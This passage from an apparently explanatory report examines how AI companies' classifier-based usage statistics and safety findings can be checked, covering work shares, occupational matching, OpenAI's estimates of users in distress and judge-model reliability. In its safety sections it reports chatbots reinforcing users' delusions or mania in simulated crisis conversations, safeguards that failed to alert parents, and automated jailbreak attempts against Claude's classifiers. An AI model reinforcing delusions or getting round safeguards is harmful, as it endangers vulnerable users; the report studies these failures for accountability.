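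A sample of 149 also leaves wide margins of error for the simpler labels. Suppose 40 of the conversations were about work and 109 were not, roughly the proportions on ChatGPT, and the classifier got 90% of each group right. Its true specificity, the share of non-work conversations it labels correctly, could then be anywhere from about 83% to 94%, because the estimate rests on only 109 conversations. With those two values, the correction formula changes the reported work share of 27% to between 14% and 25%. The sample is close to useless for rare topics, since a topic that makes up 1.9% of messages would turn up about three times in 149 conversations.

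Some of OpenAI's classifiers force a choice, such as work or not work. Chatterji and colleagues report similar qualitative results when they added an "uncertain" option, which makes it less likely that forced guesses explain the main trends. This check doesn't show how accurate the confident labels are.

### Wording, categories and scales

A classifier can follow its instruction perfectly and still produce a figure that depends on how that instruction is worded. Anthropic classed 45% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 as automation. Shao and colleagues rated consumer conversations on Claude.ai from April and May 2026 on a five-level scale of human agency, from the AI acting alone to complete human control. They counted the two lowest levels as automation, which covered 18% of conversations. Some of the difference may reflect changes in use between the two periods, but much of it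 probably comes from the definitions. Anthropic counts a request for a full memo as automation, but on the agency scale the user might be rated as leading the work because they decided what the memo should do.

Because Shao and colleagues published their instructions in full, readers can see how the wording shaped other findings. They report that 56% of conversations with a task they could assess were "consequential" or "high stakes". A task counts as "ephemeral", the lowest level, only if it is fully reversible, private *and* of minimal impact. Any task that affects outsiders, is hard to undo *or* has a high internal impact meets the definition of "consequential". The examples include a client email that needs careful wording and a quarterly report to management. Much ordinary office work meets that definition, so the finding is less surprising than the word "consequential" makes it sound.

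The choice of denominator can also change a result. Consequential and high-stakes work makes up 56% of the conversations that had a task to assess, but about 37% of all conversations, because about 34% had no such task. The group's abstract likewise reports active teaching in 67% of conversations, but that is the share of the 175,000 conversations that passed a screening question about learning. The share of the whole sample is 47%. OpenAI's data dictionary for Signals makes this confusion less likely by defining measures in formal notation that shows each one's denominator.

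Forced answers are especially misleading in questions about harm, because the descriptions of the resulting groups can exaggerate a minor fault. Anthropic warns that agreeing with a user can be described as "uncritical sycophancy" and a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence". It strongly advises against drawing conclusions about harm from facets that make Claude name a problem in every conversation. It recommends adding a "nothing notable" option or first using a separate classifier to pick out the relevant conversations.

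Shao and colleagues used such a screening step for friction, which they define as anything that impedes or slows the user's progress, and found it in 49.7% of conversations. They attribute 8.3% of those cases to hallucination, where the model made something up. Those cases are about 4% of all conversations, so a false-alarm rate of 2% would account for half of them. Identifying hallucination also requires judging the model's behaviour, and Anthropic did not validate facets of that kind in its original paper on the tool. The ten conversations per facet probably contained few examples of hallucination, if any.

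Researchers also have to choose a rating scale. Shao and colleagues first asked Claude to rate three features of users' requests from 1 to 5: how specific the language was, how far the user broke the task into steps, and how gradually the user supplied context. After the trial on WildChat, they changed the scales to 1–6, which have no middle score, to discourage the model from defaulting to 3.

The main text of the paper still describes the scales as running from 1 to 5, but the instructions in the appendix use 1 to 6. Average language specificity was 2.74, which is just below the midpoint of a five-point scale but only about a third of the way up a six-point one. Without the appendix, readers would think people's requests were rated as more precise than they were.

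Ratios between scores also depend on where the scale starts. The group reports that language specificity was 1.21 times as high for high-stakes tasks as for ephemeral ones. If one type of task averages 2.5 and another 3.0 on a scale that starts at 1, the ratio is 1.2, but if the same scale started at 0, the averages would be 1.5 and 2.0 and the ratio would be 1.33. Companies can avoid this problem by publishing the share of conversations at each score.

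### When the classifying model is retired

A label depends on the model as well as the instruction, and companies often replace their models. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera note that some model names always refer to the newest version, so the model behind the name can change without notice. They also describe work by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling, who repeated the same labelling tasks with the same model over several months. The labels varied enough to affect later estimates and their statistical significance.

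Once OpenAI withdraws GPT-5 mini, outsiders won't be able to reproduce the results exactly, because they will have the published instructions but not the model used with them. They will still be able to run a newer model on the 100,000 public messages that OpenAI labelled and count how many labels change. Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem, since researchers can keep a copy of the exact version they used.

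Changing the model that classifies conversations can also create an apparent trend. Anthropic's automation share rose by 2.4 percentage points between its first report and November 2025. A new classifier with the same sensitivity but a specificity four points lower would produce a rise of about 2.3 points even if nobody used Claude differently. A company can measure this effect by running the old and new classifiers on the same conversations before it retires the old one, and can then publish both shares.

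The same model can give slightly different results from one run to the next, so Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose that researchers run a classifier several times and report the average and the spread. A later attempt to reproduce the results would succeed if its own results fell within a margin fixed in advance, such as two standard deviations. A classifier can still be consistent and often wrong, as Gemma 4 was in three runs on political advertisements, with F1 scores of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144.

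### What the guidance asks researchers to release

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera end with rules for political scientists who use language models to label text. They start from the principle that researchers should release everything that licences and ethics allow.

| Item | What to release or report |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact name and version, any modifications, and the date of use |
| Instruction | Full final text, including category definitions, examples and the required form of the answer |
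| Development | How the researchers arrived at the final instruction, and how changes to it affected the output |
| Settings and runs | Temperature and similar settings, the number of runs, and the variation between them |
| Human labels | The labelled texts, the rules the labellers followed, and any changes to those rules |
| Code and data | Code that runs the whole analysis, with software versions and the data analysed |
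| Trained models | The final version of any model the researchers trained themselves |

They also want the archived copies to have a permanent identifier, because files on sites such as GitHub can change or disappear after publication.

The rules make exceptions for confidentiality, security and the limits of informed consent, which would cover private chatbot conversations. They give a company little reason to withhold the name of its model, its category definitions or the number of runs. A company that validates its classifier on WildChat could also release the human labels, since the conversations are already public.

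Timoneda and Vallejo Vera acknowledge that these rules won't stop someone from trying different instructions until one gives the desired result. They consider it unrealistic to ask researchers to report every attempt, so they ask for a summary instead. Baumann and colleagues want researchers to document every combination of model and instruction they tested. The stricter rule seems practical for companies, because they run their classifiers through their own software, which could record each attempt automatically.

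## What have outside checks of economic findings shown?

Outside researchers have confirmed some broad findings from the companies' usage studies, including the heavy use of chatbots for programming, business and creative work. Their results have matched the companies' more detailed figures less closely. One group rebuilt Anthropic's occupational study using public conversations and found deep AI use in about a tenth as many occupations. A survey of American workers agreed only weakly with three companies' figures on which tasks people use AI for. These researchers couldn't read the conversations the companies studied, so they often can't tell whether a company made a mistake or has different users.

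### Rebuilding Anthropic's study on WildChat

Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, used WildChat to repeat the study in which Handa and colleagues matched Claude conversations to O\*NET tasks. They started with 3.2 million non-toxic exchanges and kept the 1,674,316 that were unique and in English. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a model with downloadable weights, judged 47.2% of the requests in these exchanges to be "occupationally relevant".

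Their matching method differed from Anthropic's. A language model condensed each conversation into a single request, an embedding model found the three O\*NET tasks closest to it in meaning, and GPT-4o-mini removed any task that didn't share the request's core activity. About 85% of the relevant conversations had at least one task left after this step.

The leading fields among WildChat conversations from the United States were the arts, business and finance, programming, mathematics and science, broadly the same as in Anthropic's study. Both studies also found little use in legal services. But the largest field was the arts in WildChat and computing in Claude. The WildChat index also showed more use in protective services, which include police officers and firefighters. Somerstep and colleagues trace this to translation requests, so it probably reflects how conversations were matched to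 occupations rather than heavy chatbot use by the police.

Somerstep and colleagues call their 47.2% "remarkably similar" to OpenAI's work share for June 2024, but the two classifiers define work differently. In the example the researchers gave their model, a question about heart attack risk factors counts as relevant because the subject matters to healthcare professionals. By that reasoning, a patient's own question could count as work, which it probably wouldn't under OpenAI's instruction.

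The periods don't match either. The WildChat release covers April 2023 to July 2025, according to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026). The share of ChatGPT use that was for work changed a lot in that time. Somerstep and colleagues write that it rose in 2025, but Chatterji and colleagues found that it had fallen to 27% by June of that year. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) describes a similar decline in OpenAI's newer statistics, from 51.6% of consumer requests to 32.2%.

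The largest disagreement is over how many occupations show AI use in at least three quarters of their tasks. The share was 0.4% in the WildChat index, or about four out of more than 900 occupations, compared with about 4% in Anthropic's study.

Both figures depend on how many conversations a task must appear in to be counted. Anthropic's study set this threshold at 15. Somerstep and colleagues adjusted it because they had fewer conversations, but they don't state the new value alongside the result. Scaling Anthropic's threshold down in proportion would give about 12. Another chart in their paper counts tasks that appear at least four times, and they may have used that threshold here too.

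A smaller sample probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The matching step allowed up to three tasks per conversation and produced about 1.67 million matches, more than Anthropic would get by assigning one task to each of a million conversations. If the depth figure uses all those matches, they must be concentrated in fewer tasks. WildChat's users may use the chatbot for a narrower range of work, or the embedding model may keep returning the same tasks. Somerstep and colleagues published their code, so anyone can rerun their calculation with other thresholds, but outsiders can't try a lower threshold on Anthropic's figure because Anthropic removed the smallest tasks before publishing its tables.

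Somerstep and colleagues also tested the embedding model that Anthropic had used. O\*NET arranges its tasks in a hierarchy, so they checked whether entries more steps apart in the hierarchy also had embeddings farther apart. The correlation was 0.20 for the model Anthropic used, 0.25 for the newer one they used themselves, and 0.31 for a larger version of the newer one. All three correlations are low, and the test doesn't measure how often either method picks the right task for a conversation. The embedding model also matters less in Anthropic's method, where Claude picks the task by working down a tree, than in one where embeddings select the only three candidates.

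### Telling a difference in data from a difference in method

Somerstep and colleagues changed both the conversations and the method, so the gap between 4% and 0.4% could come from either. Separating the two would take at least one more result:

| | Anthropic's method | Somerstep and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Claude conversations | About 4% | Unknown |
| WildChat conversations | Unknown | 0.4% |

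Anthropic could fill in the lower left cell by running its pipeline on WildChat and publishing the task it assigned to each conversation. If its method gave 3% on WildChat, most of the gap would come from the difference in methods, because both figures in the bottom row would describe the same conversations. If it gave 0.5%, the two methods would give nearly the same figure, and most of the gap would come from differences between Claude's users and WildChat's.

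This release would not expose any Claude users. It would cost about $800, based on the price Tamkin and colleagues gave for a similar analysis. OpenAI has already made the same kind of release for part of WildChat.

The labels wouldn't settle everything, because a method can work well on one set of conversations and badly on another. Anthropic found in its 2026 pilot that some of the outside researchers' questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. To measure that effect, Anthropic would have to run the outside method on Claude conversations too, or let someone else do it.

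The AI Observatory, launched in August 2026, applied one part of Anthropic's method, its work filter, to conversations from other sources. Guo reports in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* that researchers from MIT, Stanford and other institutions combined seven existing datasets, all collected with users' consent. The combined data covers 24,521 conversations between 5,000 people and 52 models, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, from 2023 to 2025. Anka Reuel, who co-leads the project, told Guo that there is "no independent source to corroborate" company reports.

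Anthropic's filter reportedly removed 48% of these conversations. This affects comparisons between the two projects, though it doesn't contradict Anthropic's results. If a topic makes up 10% of all conversations and every conversation about it passes the filter, it makes up 19% of what remains. Comparing percentages with Anthropic's is therefore fair only if both sets were calculated before filtering or both after. To judge whether Claude's users are unusual, a reader would also need to know what share of Claude's own conversations the same filter removed.

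The Observatory's range of models is useful for spotting patterns that hold across companies, but its sample is too small to check detailed occupational findings. Removing 48% of the conversations leaves about 12,750, an average of 14 for each O\*NET occupation.

### Asking workers what they use AI for

A survey avoids some of these problems because it starts with people instead of conversations. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They looked up the ten most important tasks for each worker's occupation in O\*NET, then asked workers which of those tasks they performed and which they regularly used AI for.

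The researchers converted the answers into shares of AI use across 332 O\*NET work activities and compared them with data from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They left out Google because it hasn't published its data by task. The check isn't entirely independent of the companies, since one of the researchers, David Deming, also co-wrote OpenAI's 2025 study.

The table shows how closely each pair of sources agreed, first on the 332 detailed activities and then after the researchers merged them into broader groups. A correlation of 1 means two sets of shares rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

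| Sources compared | 332 activities | 37 groups | 9 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey and ChatGPT | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Survey and Claude | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Survey and Copilot | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| ChatGPT and Claude | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| ChatGPT and Copilot | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Claude and Copilot | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

A few very large categories cause much of the disagreement in the first column. For each company, a single activity accounts for at least half of the total squared difference from the survey. When Bick and colleagues compared only the activities' rankings, the correlations rose to 0.35–0.57 with the survey and 0.62–0.69 between companies. The sources therefore agree more on which activities are common than on how common they are.

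Bick and colleagues think the companies' classifiers put too many conversations into generic activities. OpenAI's classifier assigned 15.1% of use to "Edit written materials or documents", but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists that activity. Many more people edit text at work, but O\*NET usually treats their editing as part of a larger task, such as preparing a report or drafting a legal document. If a lawyer asks for help tidying up three paragraphs without mentioning their job, a classifier will probably assign the request to the generic activity.

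This matters for figures on occupations, because a method that goes from tasks to occupations will credit a lawyer's request to editors if the request counts as editing. Bick and colleagues conclude that occupation shares built this way are probably inaccurate, yet other economists already use them to study AI's effects on jobs. Bick and colleagues suggest sorting conversations by basic activities such as writing instead, and writing ranks first in both their survey and OpenAI's data. They also point to a later OpenAI study that labels widely shared tasks such as editing as generic instead of assigning them to particular occupations.

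The survey has the opposite weakness. Workers could report AI use only for ten tasks tied to their occupation, so a nurse who uses a chatbot to edit emails may have had no way to report it. That helps explain why editing accounts for 0.1% of AI use in the survey. Workers may also forget some of their AI use or prefer not to admit it.

Even with perfect classification, the two kinds of figures would differ. Bick and colleagues write a task's share of conversations as

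*c* = *ω* · *a* · *n* / *C*

where *ω* measures how common the task is in the economy, *a* is the share of workers doing it who use AI, *n* is the number of chats it takes, and *C* is the total number of chats. Suppose half the workers doing each of two tasks use AI, but the second task is twice as common and takes three times as many chats. It will then have six times the share of conversations, even though adoption is the same.

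Conversation logs also leave out people who don't use AI. The survey includes them, and it found no task for which more than 70% of workers used AI. A task can easily pass a threshold of 15 conversations even if most people who do it have never tried a chatbot.

Bick and colleagues can't say how much of the disagreement comes from classification and how much from differences between users. A table comparing the task assigned to each conversation with the user's actual occupation would help separate the two. OpenAI could once have made such a table from its 2025 study, but the data on users' jobs no longer exist.

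The comparison is now easier to repeat. In October 2026, OpenAI released ChatGPT data on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries, which it describes in *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026). Bick and colleagues had used OpenAI's February release and Anthropic's from March 2025.

### How a platform's users shape the results

In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) tested how much a platform's mix of users can change a finding about jobs. They first compared each occupation's share of conversations with its share of US employment. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer Claude conversations and 52% of enterprise ones, but 3.4% of jobs. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs but account for 0.7% of conversations.

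Economists combine such conversation shares with ratings of what AI can do to give each occupation an "exposure" score. They then check whether employment has changed more in highly exposed occupations. Yin and Ogut made ten versions of one such score, which Anthropic researchers had designed. They changed only the source of the conversation shares and kept the ratings, the statistical model and the employment data the same. The employment data came from a US census survey with 13.1 million person-year observations from 2015 to 2024.

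The estimated effect on employment after 2022 varied by a factor of 1.9 across the ten versions. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points using the earliest consumer data from Claude, and 0.22 points using the latest. Replacing the consumer data with enterprise data from the same company reversed the sign of the estimate in every release that had both.

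This check comes closer to isolating the effect of the data than the ones on WildChat, because Anthropic classified both products' data with the same procedure. Yin and Ogut conclude that the difference comes from who uses each product. It may also come from how people use each one, since a company's software can send Claude thousands of similar requests that no employee would type into a chat window.

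To correct for the mix of users, Yin and Ogut divided each occupation's score by

*ψ* = (occupation's share of conversations) / (occupation's share of employment)

For computer and mathematical occupations on consumer Claude, *ψ* is about 9.4. The correction shrank the employment estimate based on Anthropic's data by 93%, leaving it statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimate based on Microsoft Copilot, whose users more closely resemble the overall workforce, shrank by 42% and remained significant. In a separate analysis, an association with official projections of employment growth fell from 0.70 to 0.38 percentage points.

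These results are a good reason to distrust any employment estimate that relies on one platform, but they don't show that the corrected figures are right. An occupation can have a high *ψ* because the platform attracts unusual users or because people in that occupation use AI more, and the correction removes both effects. That is appropriate for a score of what AI could do in an occupation, but not for a score of actual use. Yin and Ogut also assume that the mix of tasks within each occupation is skewed in the same direction as the mix of occupations, an assumption they can't test with current data.

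The classifier's errors also affect the correction. A biologist who asks Claude for help with code adds to the computing total. If Bick and colleagues are right about generic tasks, misclassification explains part of why the user base looks unusual. A table linking assigned tasks to users' real jobs would help here too.

### Checking estimates of time saved

Anthropic has also used Claude to estimate how much time AI saves, and researchers can turn such estimates into a figure for the whole economy. Bick and colleagues show what that requires. If every task takes the same number of chats, the gain in productivity is

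Δ*Y*/*Y* = *a* · Σ *c*<sub>t</sub>*g*<sub>t</sub>

where *g*<sub>t</sub> is the gain on task *t*, *c*<sub>t</sub> is that task's share of AI use, and *a* is now the share of all work for which people use AI. Conversation logs can supply *c*<sub>t</sub>, and Claude can estimate *g*<sub>t</sub>, but *a* has to come from elsewhere. According to Bick and colleagues, Anthropic's 2025 estimate assumed that everyone uses AI for the tasks that suit it. If the average gain on those tasks were 20% but people used AI for only a quarter of the work, the actual gain would be 5%.

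The estimates of *g*<sub>t</sub> need checking too. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, is studying time savings in Claude Code through Anthropic's 2026 pilot. It compares how long a task took with Claude to Claude's guess at how long it would have taken without AI. Early results suggest that newer models save more time. METR also compared Claude's guesses to known completion times from an earlier study of developers. Anthropic reports that the two were correlated but gives no figure.

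A correlation shows that Claude can tell long tasks from short ones, but its estimates could still be far too high. Suppose three tasks take developers 30, 60 and 120 minutes, and Claude guesses 60, 120 and 240. The correlation is perfect, yet every guess is double the true time. If a developer using Claude finishes the second task in 30 minutes, the true saving is 50%, but using Claude's guess of 120 minutes would give 75%.

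Comparisons between models are safer, because a constant error cancels out. If Claude doubles every estimate, the older and newer models both look twice as fast as they are, and the ratio between them stays correct. The error won't cancel if people give newer models longer tasks and Claude misjudges long tasks more than short ones. METR could let readers check whether it does by publishing the estimated and actual time for each task in the developer study. That table couldn't show how many Claude Code tasks people would have skipped without AI. For those tasks, the "time saved" isn't time anyone would have spent.

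### Conversations that outsiders can study themselves

Researchers can already study several collections of real conversations that the companies did not release. *WildChat* offered people free access to chatbots in exchange for permission to publish their conversations. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gathered conversations that users had made public through share links, and *sharetrawl* (2026) adds to that collection every week. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a panel of 73,852 people in the United States shared a year of their ChatGPT conversations with researchers.

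| Collection | Conversations | Period | What others can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 3.2 million in the non-toxic version | April 2023 to July 2025 | Full text |
| ShareChat | 142,808 from five platforms | April 2023 to October 2025 | Full text |
| sharetrawl | 244,484 from nine platforms | Last updated September 2026 | Full text, subject to conditions |
| State of the Prompt | 3.4 million from ChatGPT | July 2025 to June 2026 | Aggregate data |

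WildChat is the most convenient dataset for checking classifiers, but its users are unusual. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that they are more technically literate than average because the chatbots ran on Hugging Face. It also cites research showing that heavy users dominate the collection. The conversations are also short, and *ThoughtTrace* (2026) reports that more than 60% have only two turns. A study of WildChat could therefore miss much of the back-and-forth that Anthropic counts as task iteration or feedback loops.

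Shared links are more recent and cover more products, but people choose which conversations to share, and they probably share funny or impressive answers more often than routine spreadsheet formulas. This selection matters more for estimating how common a use is than for finding examples of harmful output, which is one of the purposes of sharetrawl.

The Rutgers panel is better suited to estimating shares because its members provided a full year of usage data. It also shows how much the question given to a classifier can affect the result. Health was the most common subject, at 10.2%, when a language model chose one main subject for each conversation from a list of 28. The share was 22% when a classifier checked every conversation for health content, including emotional support.

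Work seems much less common in the Rutgers data than in OpenAI's. In the Rutgers data, the share of conversations with work as their main subject peaks at about one in nine, in mid-morning, while around 30% of requests in OpenAI's data are work-related. Both figures could be right, because a programmer debugging code for an employer is using ChatGPT for work, but the conversation's main subject may be programming. Outsiders can't relabel the conversations to check whether this explains the difference, because Rutgers, like the companies, publishes only aggregate data.

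Other researchers buy access to donated conversations. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini histories from participants paid by Measure Protocol, a data company. Only the research team could see the conversations, so other outsiders can't check the labels here either.

All these collections depend on people choosing to take part or share a link, and those with the most sensitive conversations are probably the least likely to do so. The Rutgers figures also leave out children and anyone outside the United States. All the collections probably contain little use through company accounts, since employees usually can't share an employer's confidential material. They probably also contain little use of coding agents and automated software, which doesn't take place in a chat window.

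The company's chat logs have not shown whether missing information about people's jobs explains the gap between the logs and the survey, but researchers could still test this directly with donated conversations. If panel members also stated their occupations, researchers could run a classifier on each conversation twice, with and without the person's job, and count how often the assigned task changed.

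## What should be released with a safety finding?

Bick and colleagues could test the companies' economic figures against a survey of workers. Safety findings seldom have an outside comparison like this, so checking them depends more on what the company releases, and also on what the classifier is for.

Some classifiers measure behaviour so that a company can report, for example, how often a model gave dangerous advice. In a safety test, a judge model usually does this. Other classifiers are filters inside a product that block a request, pass it to a different model, or alert someone.

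OpenAI began testing a filter of this kind in September 2025. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that a "safety routing system" may switch to another model when a conversation turns to sensitive or emotional topics. The system decides message by message. OpenAI might reasonably want it to react to faint signs of distress, because sending an ordinary message to a more careful model does little harm. But a count of those switches would then overestimate how many users were in distress.

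### What an outsider needs to check each kind of claim

| Item | Claim about a model's or users' behaviour | Claim about a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The test prompts, or the rule for sampling real conversations | The harmful and the ordinary requests in the test |
| Instructions | The full text the judge model receives | The policy on what the filter should and shouldn't stop |
| Scale | A definition of every score | What each response means, such as a warning, a switch of model or a block |
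| Human agreement | How often qualified people agree with each other and with the judge | The same, especially for borderline requests |
| Sample transcripts | Examples at each score, including some near the pass mark | Examples of correct blocks, misses and wrongful blocks |
| Error rates | False alarms and missed cases | Harmful requests let through and ordinary requests blocked |
| Threshold | The score that counts as a failure, and the result that would change the conclusion | Both error rates at several settings |

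When a company uses a classifier to estimate how common something is, it can use human labels to correct the estimate for the classifier's errors. It can't undo a filter's errors this way, because each one has already affected someone, for example by blocking a student's harmless question or leaving a person in crisis without help. The rates of missed cases and of wrongly blocked requests both matter, since a filter that blocked everything would never miss a harmful request. Anthropic reported both for its "constitutional classifiers" in early 2025. In an automated test, the success rate of attempts to get round Claude's safeguards fell from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points.

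Those rates don't show whether the whole safeguard works, because something has to happen after the classifier raises a flag. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who couldn't keep up with the disturbing messages they had to read, so even a correct flag could be reviewed too late. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a similar failure. To find the cause, an outsider would need to know whether the classifier missed the danger signs or caught them but the alert never went out.

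Outside testers can find such failures without the company's records. Common Sense Media, a child safety group, called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding that it failed in five areas, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. But testers would need the company's logs to find out how often the same failures happen to real teenagers.

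### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of three kinds of distress and gave evidence that an updated GPT-5 model handled such conversations better.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
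| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Good replies on an automated test, August and October versions of GPT-5 | 27%, 92% | 77%, 91% | 50%, 97% |
| Estimated fall in poor replies in real use | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in poor replies compared with the older GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million. With that many users, the first row would represent about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. Some people belong to more than one group.

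OpenAI published a short description of each category and warned that its estimates might "change materially" as its methods improved. It explained in a footnote that detecting a useful share of rare cases means accepting some false alarms. It didn't publish the classifier's instructions, the number of conversations it had sampled, or any error rates or margins of error. It also didn't say whether it had corrected the shares for classifier errors.

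The footnote names the two rates a reader would need. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall is another name for sensitivity. If the published figure is the raw share of flagged users, then

true share = flagged share × precision / recall

With a precision of 40% and a recall of 80%, the true share for psychosis or mania would be 0.035%, or 280,000 people. If the two rates were swapped, it would be 0.14%, or 1.1 million. Clinicians could estimate precision by reading a few hundred flagged conversations. Recall is harder to estimate because the missed cases are scattered among the hundreds of millions of users whom the classifier didn't flag.

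For suicide, the two figures also use different definitions. The share of users covers "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", while the share of messages covers explicit *or implicit* signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. So a reader can't divide one by the other to work out how many such messages a user in danger sends.

A weekly share also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly total could be anywhere from 560,000, if the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, to 29 million, if they were different people each week. OpenAI could narrow this range by publishing monthly and yearly shares.

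### How far the definition moves the number

McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, measured how much the share of conversations about mental health depends on the definition. They ran one classifier over 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat. The share was 0.21% when they counted only real people explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, and 4.90%, or 23 times as high, when they counted every conversation in which mental health came up. The margin of sampling error was under 0.1 percentage points for both figures.

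They also published the classifier validation that OpenAI left out. Two people labelled 370 conversations, and a third settled their 22 disagreements. Measured against these labels, the classifier had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95%. The two reviewers agreed on 94% of the conversations, but kappa, which allows for chance agreement, was 0.65. Raw agreement overstates reliability when a category is rare, because most conversations obviously don't belong in it.

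Publishing these rates also lets readers notice a discrepancy. Together with the reported precision of 67%, the rates imply that the classifier flagged about 50 of the 370 conversations, or 14%, but it flagged only 4.90% of the full collection even under the broad definition. The 370 may have included a higher share of mental health conversations, or the yes-or-no label in the validation may have been looser than either published definition. Either way, the 95% specificity is not a sound basis for correcting the 4.90%, and it is even less informative about the 0.21%. OpenAI's estimates may or may not have a similar problem.

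Without a clear denominator, readers can also see agreement where there is none. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* puts the prevalence of AI-related psychosis at 0.013% and describes this as converging with OpenAI's figures. But the hospital estimate is a share of patients who already had a psychosis diagnosis, while OpenAI's figures are shares of all users or all messages, so there is no reason to expect them to match.

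### What the clinicians agreed about

OpenAI reports that its clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time when rating whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable, in a review of more than 1,800 replies. This figure doesn't show whether they would agree on which users are in distress, which is the judgment the prevalence estimates depend on.

Even for the replies, the percentage agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how many the clinicians rated desirable. If they rated half the replies desirable, agreement of 71–77% would mean a kappa of 0.42–0.54. If they rated 80% desirable, kappa would be only 0.09–0.28, because raters who both choose "desirable" most of the time will often agree by chance. A two-by-two table of the ratings would let readers calculate kappa.

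The clinicians also found smaller improvements than the automated test showed. In conversations about psychosis and mania, the rate of poor replies fell by 89% on the automated test, from 73% to 8%, and by 39% in the clinicians' evaluation. The two comparisons used different older models, so their results needn't match. The judge model may also grade more leniently than a clinician would. OpenAI could check this by having clinicians grade a sample of replies from the automated test.

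Some evidence suggests that judge models are often lenient. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2026) compared four judge models with human experts across 70,000 ratings. The judges systematically gave higher scores than the experts. They were reliable on whether a reply was informative or offered guidance, less precise on empathy, and partly unreliable on safety. If a judge raised every score by the same amount, the ranking of two models wouldn't change, but more replies would clear a fixed pass mark.

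The choice of test cases probably widened the gap between the two GPT-5 versions too. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). This is a sensible way to find faults, but it can exaggerate the difference between models. Suppose two models each fail on a different 10% of conversations. On a test made only of the first model's failures, the first scores zero and the second does well, though neither is better overall. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent average use, and its estimates for real conversations also show an improvement.

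### What critics asked for, and what has come out since

The next day, Steven Adler, who led safety research projects at OpenAI until late 2024, objected in the *New York Times* that OpenAI had given no figures for earlier months, so the public couldn't tell whether the problem was growing or shrinking. He called for regular reports. This is a modest request because OpenAI wouldn't have to release any conversations. But the reports would show a trend only if OpenAI kept the classifier fixed or ran the old and new versions side by side. OpenAI warns that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones.

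Researchers have asked companies to release more. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes how Jared Moore and colleagues at Stanford, who had no company data, studied nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people. They found that both the user and the chatbot contribute to a delusion. Some of their material came from the Human Line Project, which has collected almost 450 accounts from people harmed by such delusions or from their families. Such a collection can show how delusions develop, but not how common they are. Eric Lin, a psychiatrist at Stanford, told Mills Rodrigo that more openness from the large companies would allow better-informed laws.

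McBain and colleagues want reports to separate three tiers: crises, requests for clinical help, and broader emotional conversations. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that the danger often builds up over days or weeks, even when no single message looks unsafe. A classifier that reads one message at a time would miss this. OpenAI has since worked on recognising risks of self-harm and harm to others that only become clear over time, and has published some results from internal tests.

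The fullest release so far came from outside the companies. In August 2026 Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 model variants and 157 invented users, many of them in crisis. Judge models scored the conversations for 14 kinds of behaviour, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Transluce released the transcripts, over a million judging results, the descriptions of the invented users and the scoring rules, so an outsider who disagrees with a score can read the conversation behind it.

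Transluce found that the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of the simulated conversations, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. This supports OpenAI's claim that its newer models do better, though it doesn't test OpenAI's own percentages. Transluce could reach the older models only through the API, where they may have behaved differently than in the chatbot apps. For current models, it had special access to compare the two, and found that the apps were not generally safer than the API, apart from showing banners with sources of help.

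OpenAI and Anthropic also gave Transluce anonymised information about real conversations on mental health, and Transluce published a dataset based on it. The dataset describes how people raise these subjects, which makes simulations more realistic. To check the 0.07% figure, outsiders would still need the error rates of the classifier that produced it.

### STREAM, a checklist for dangerous-capability tests

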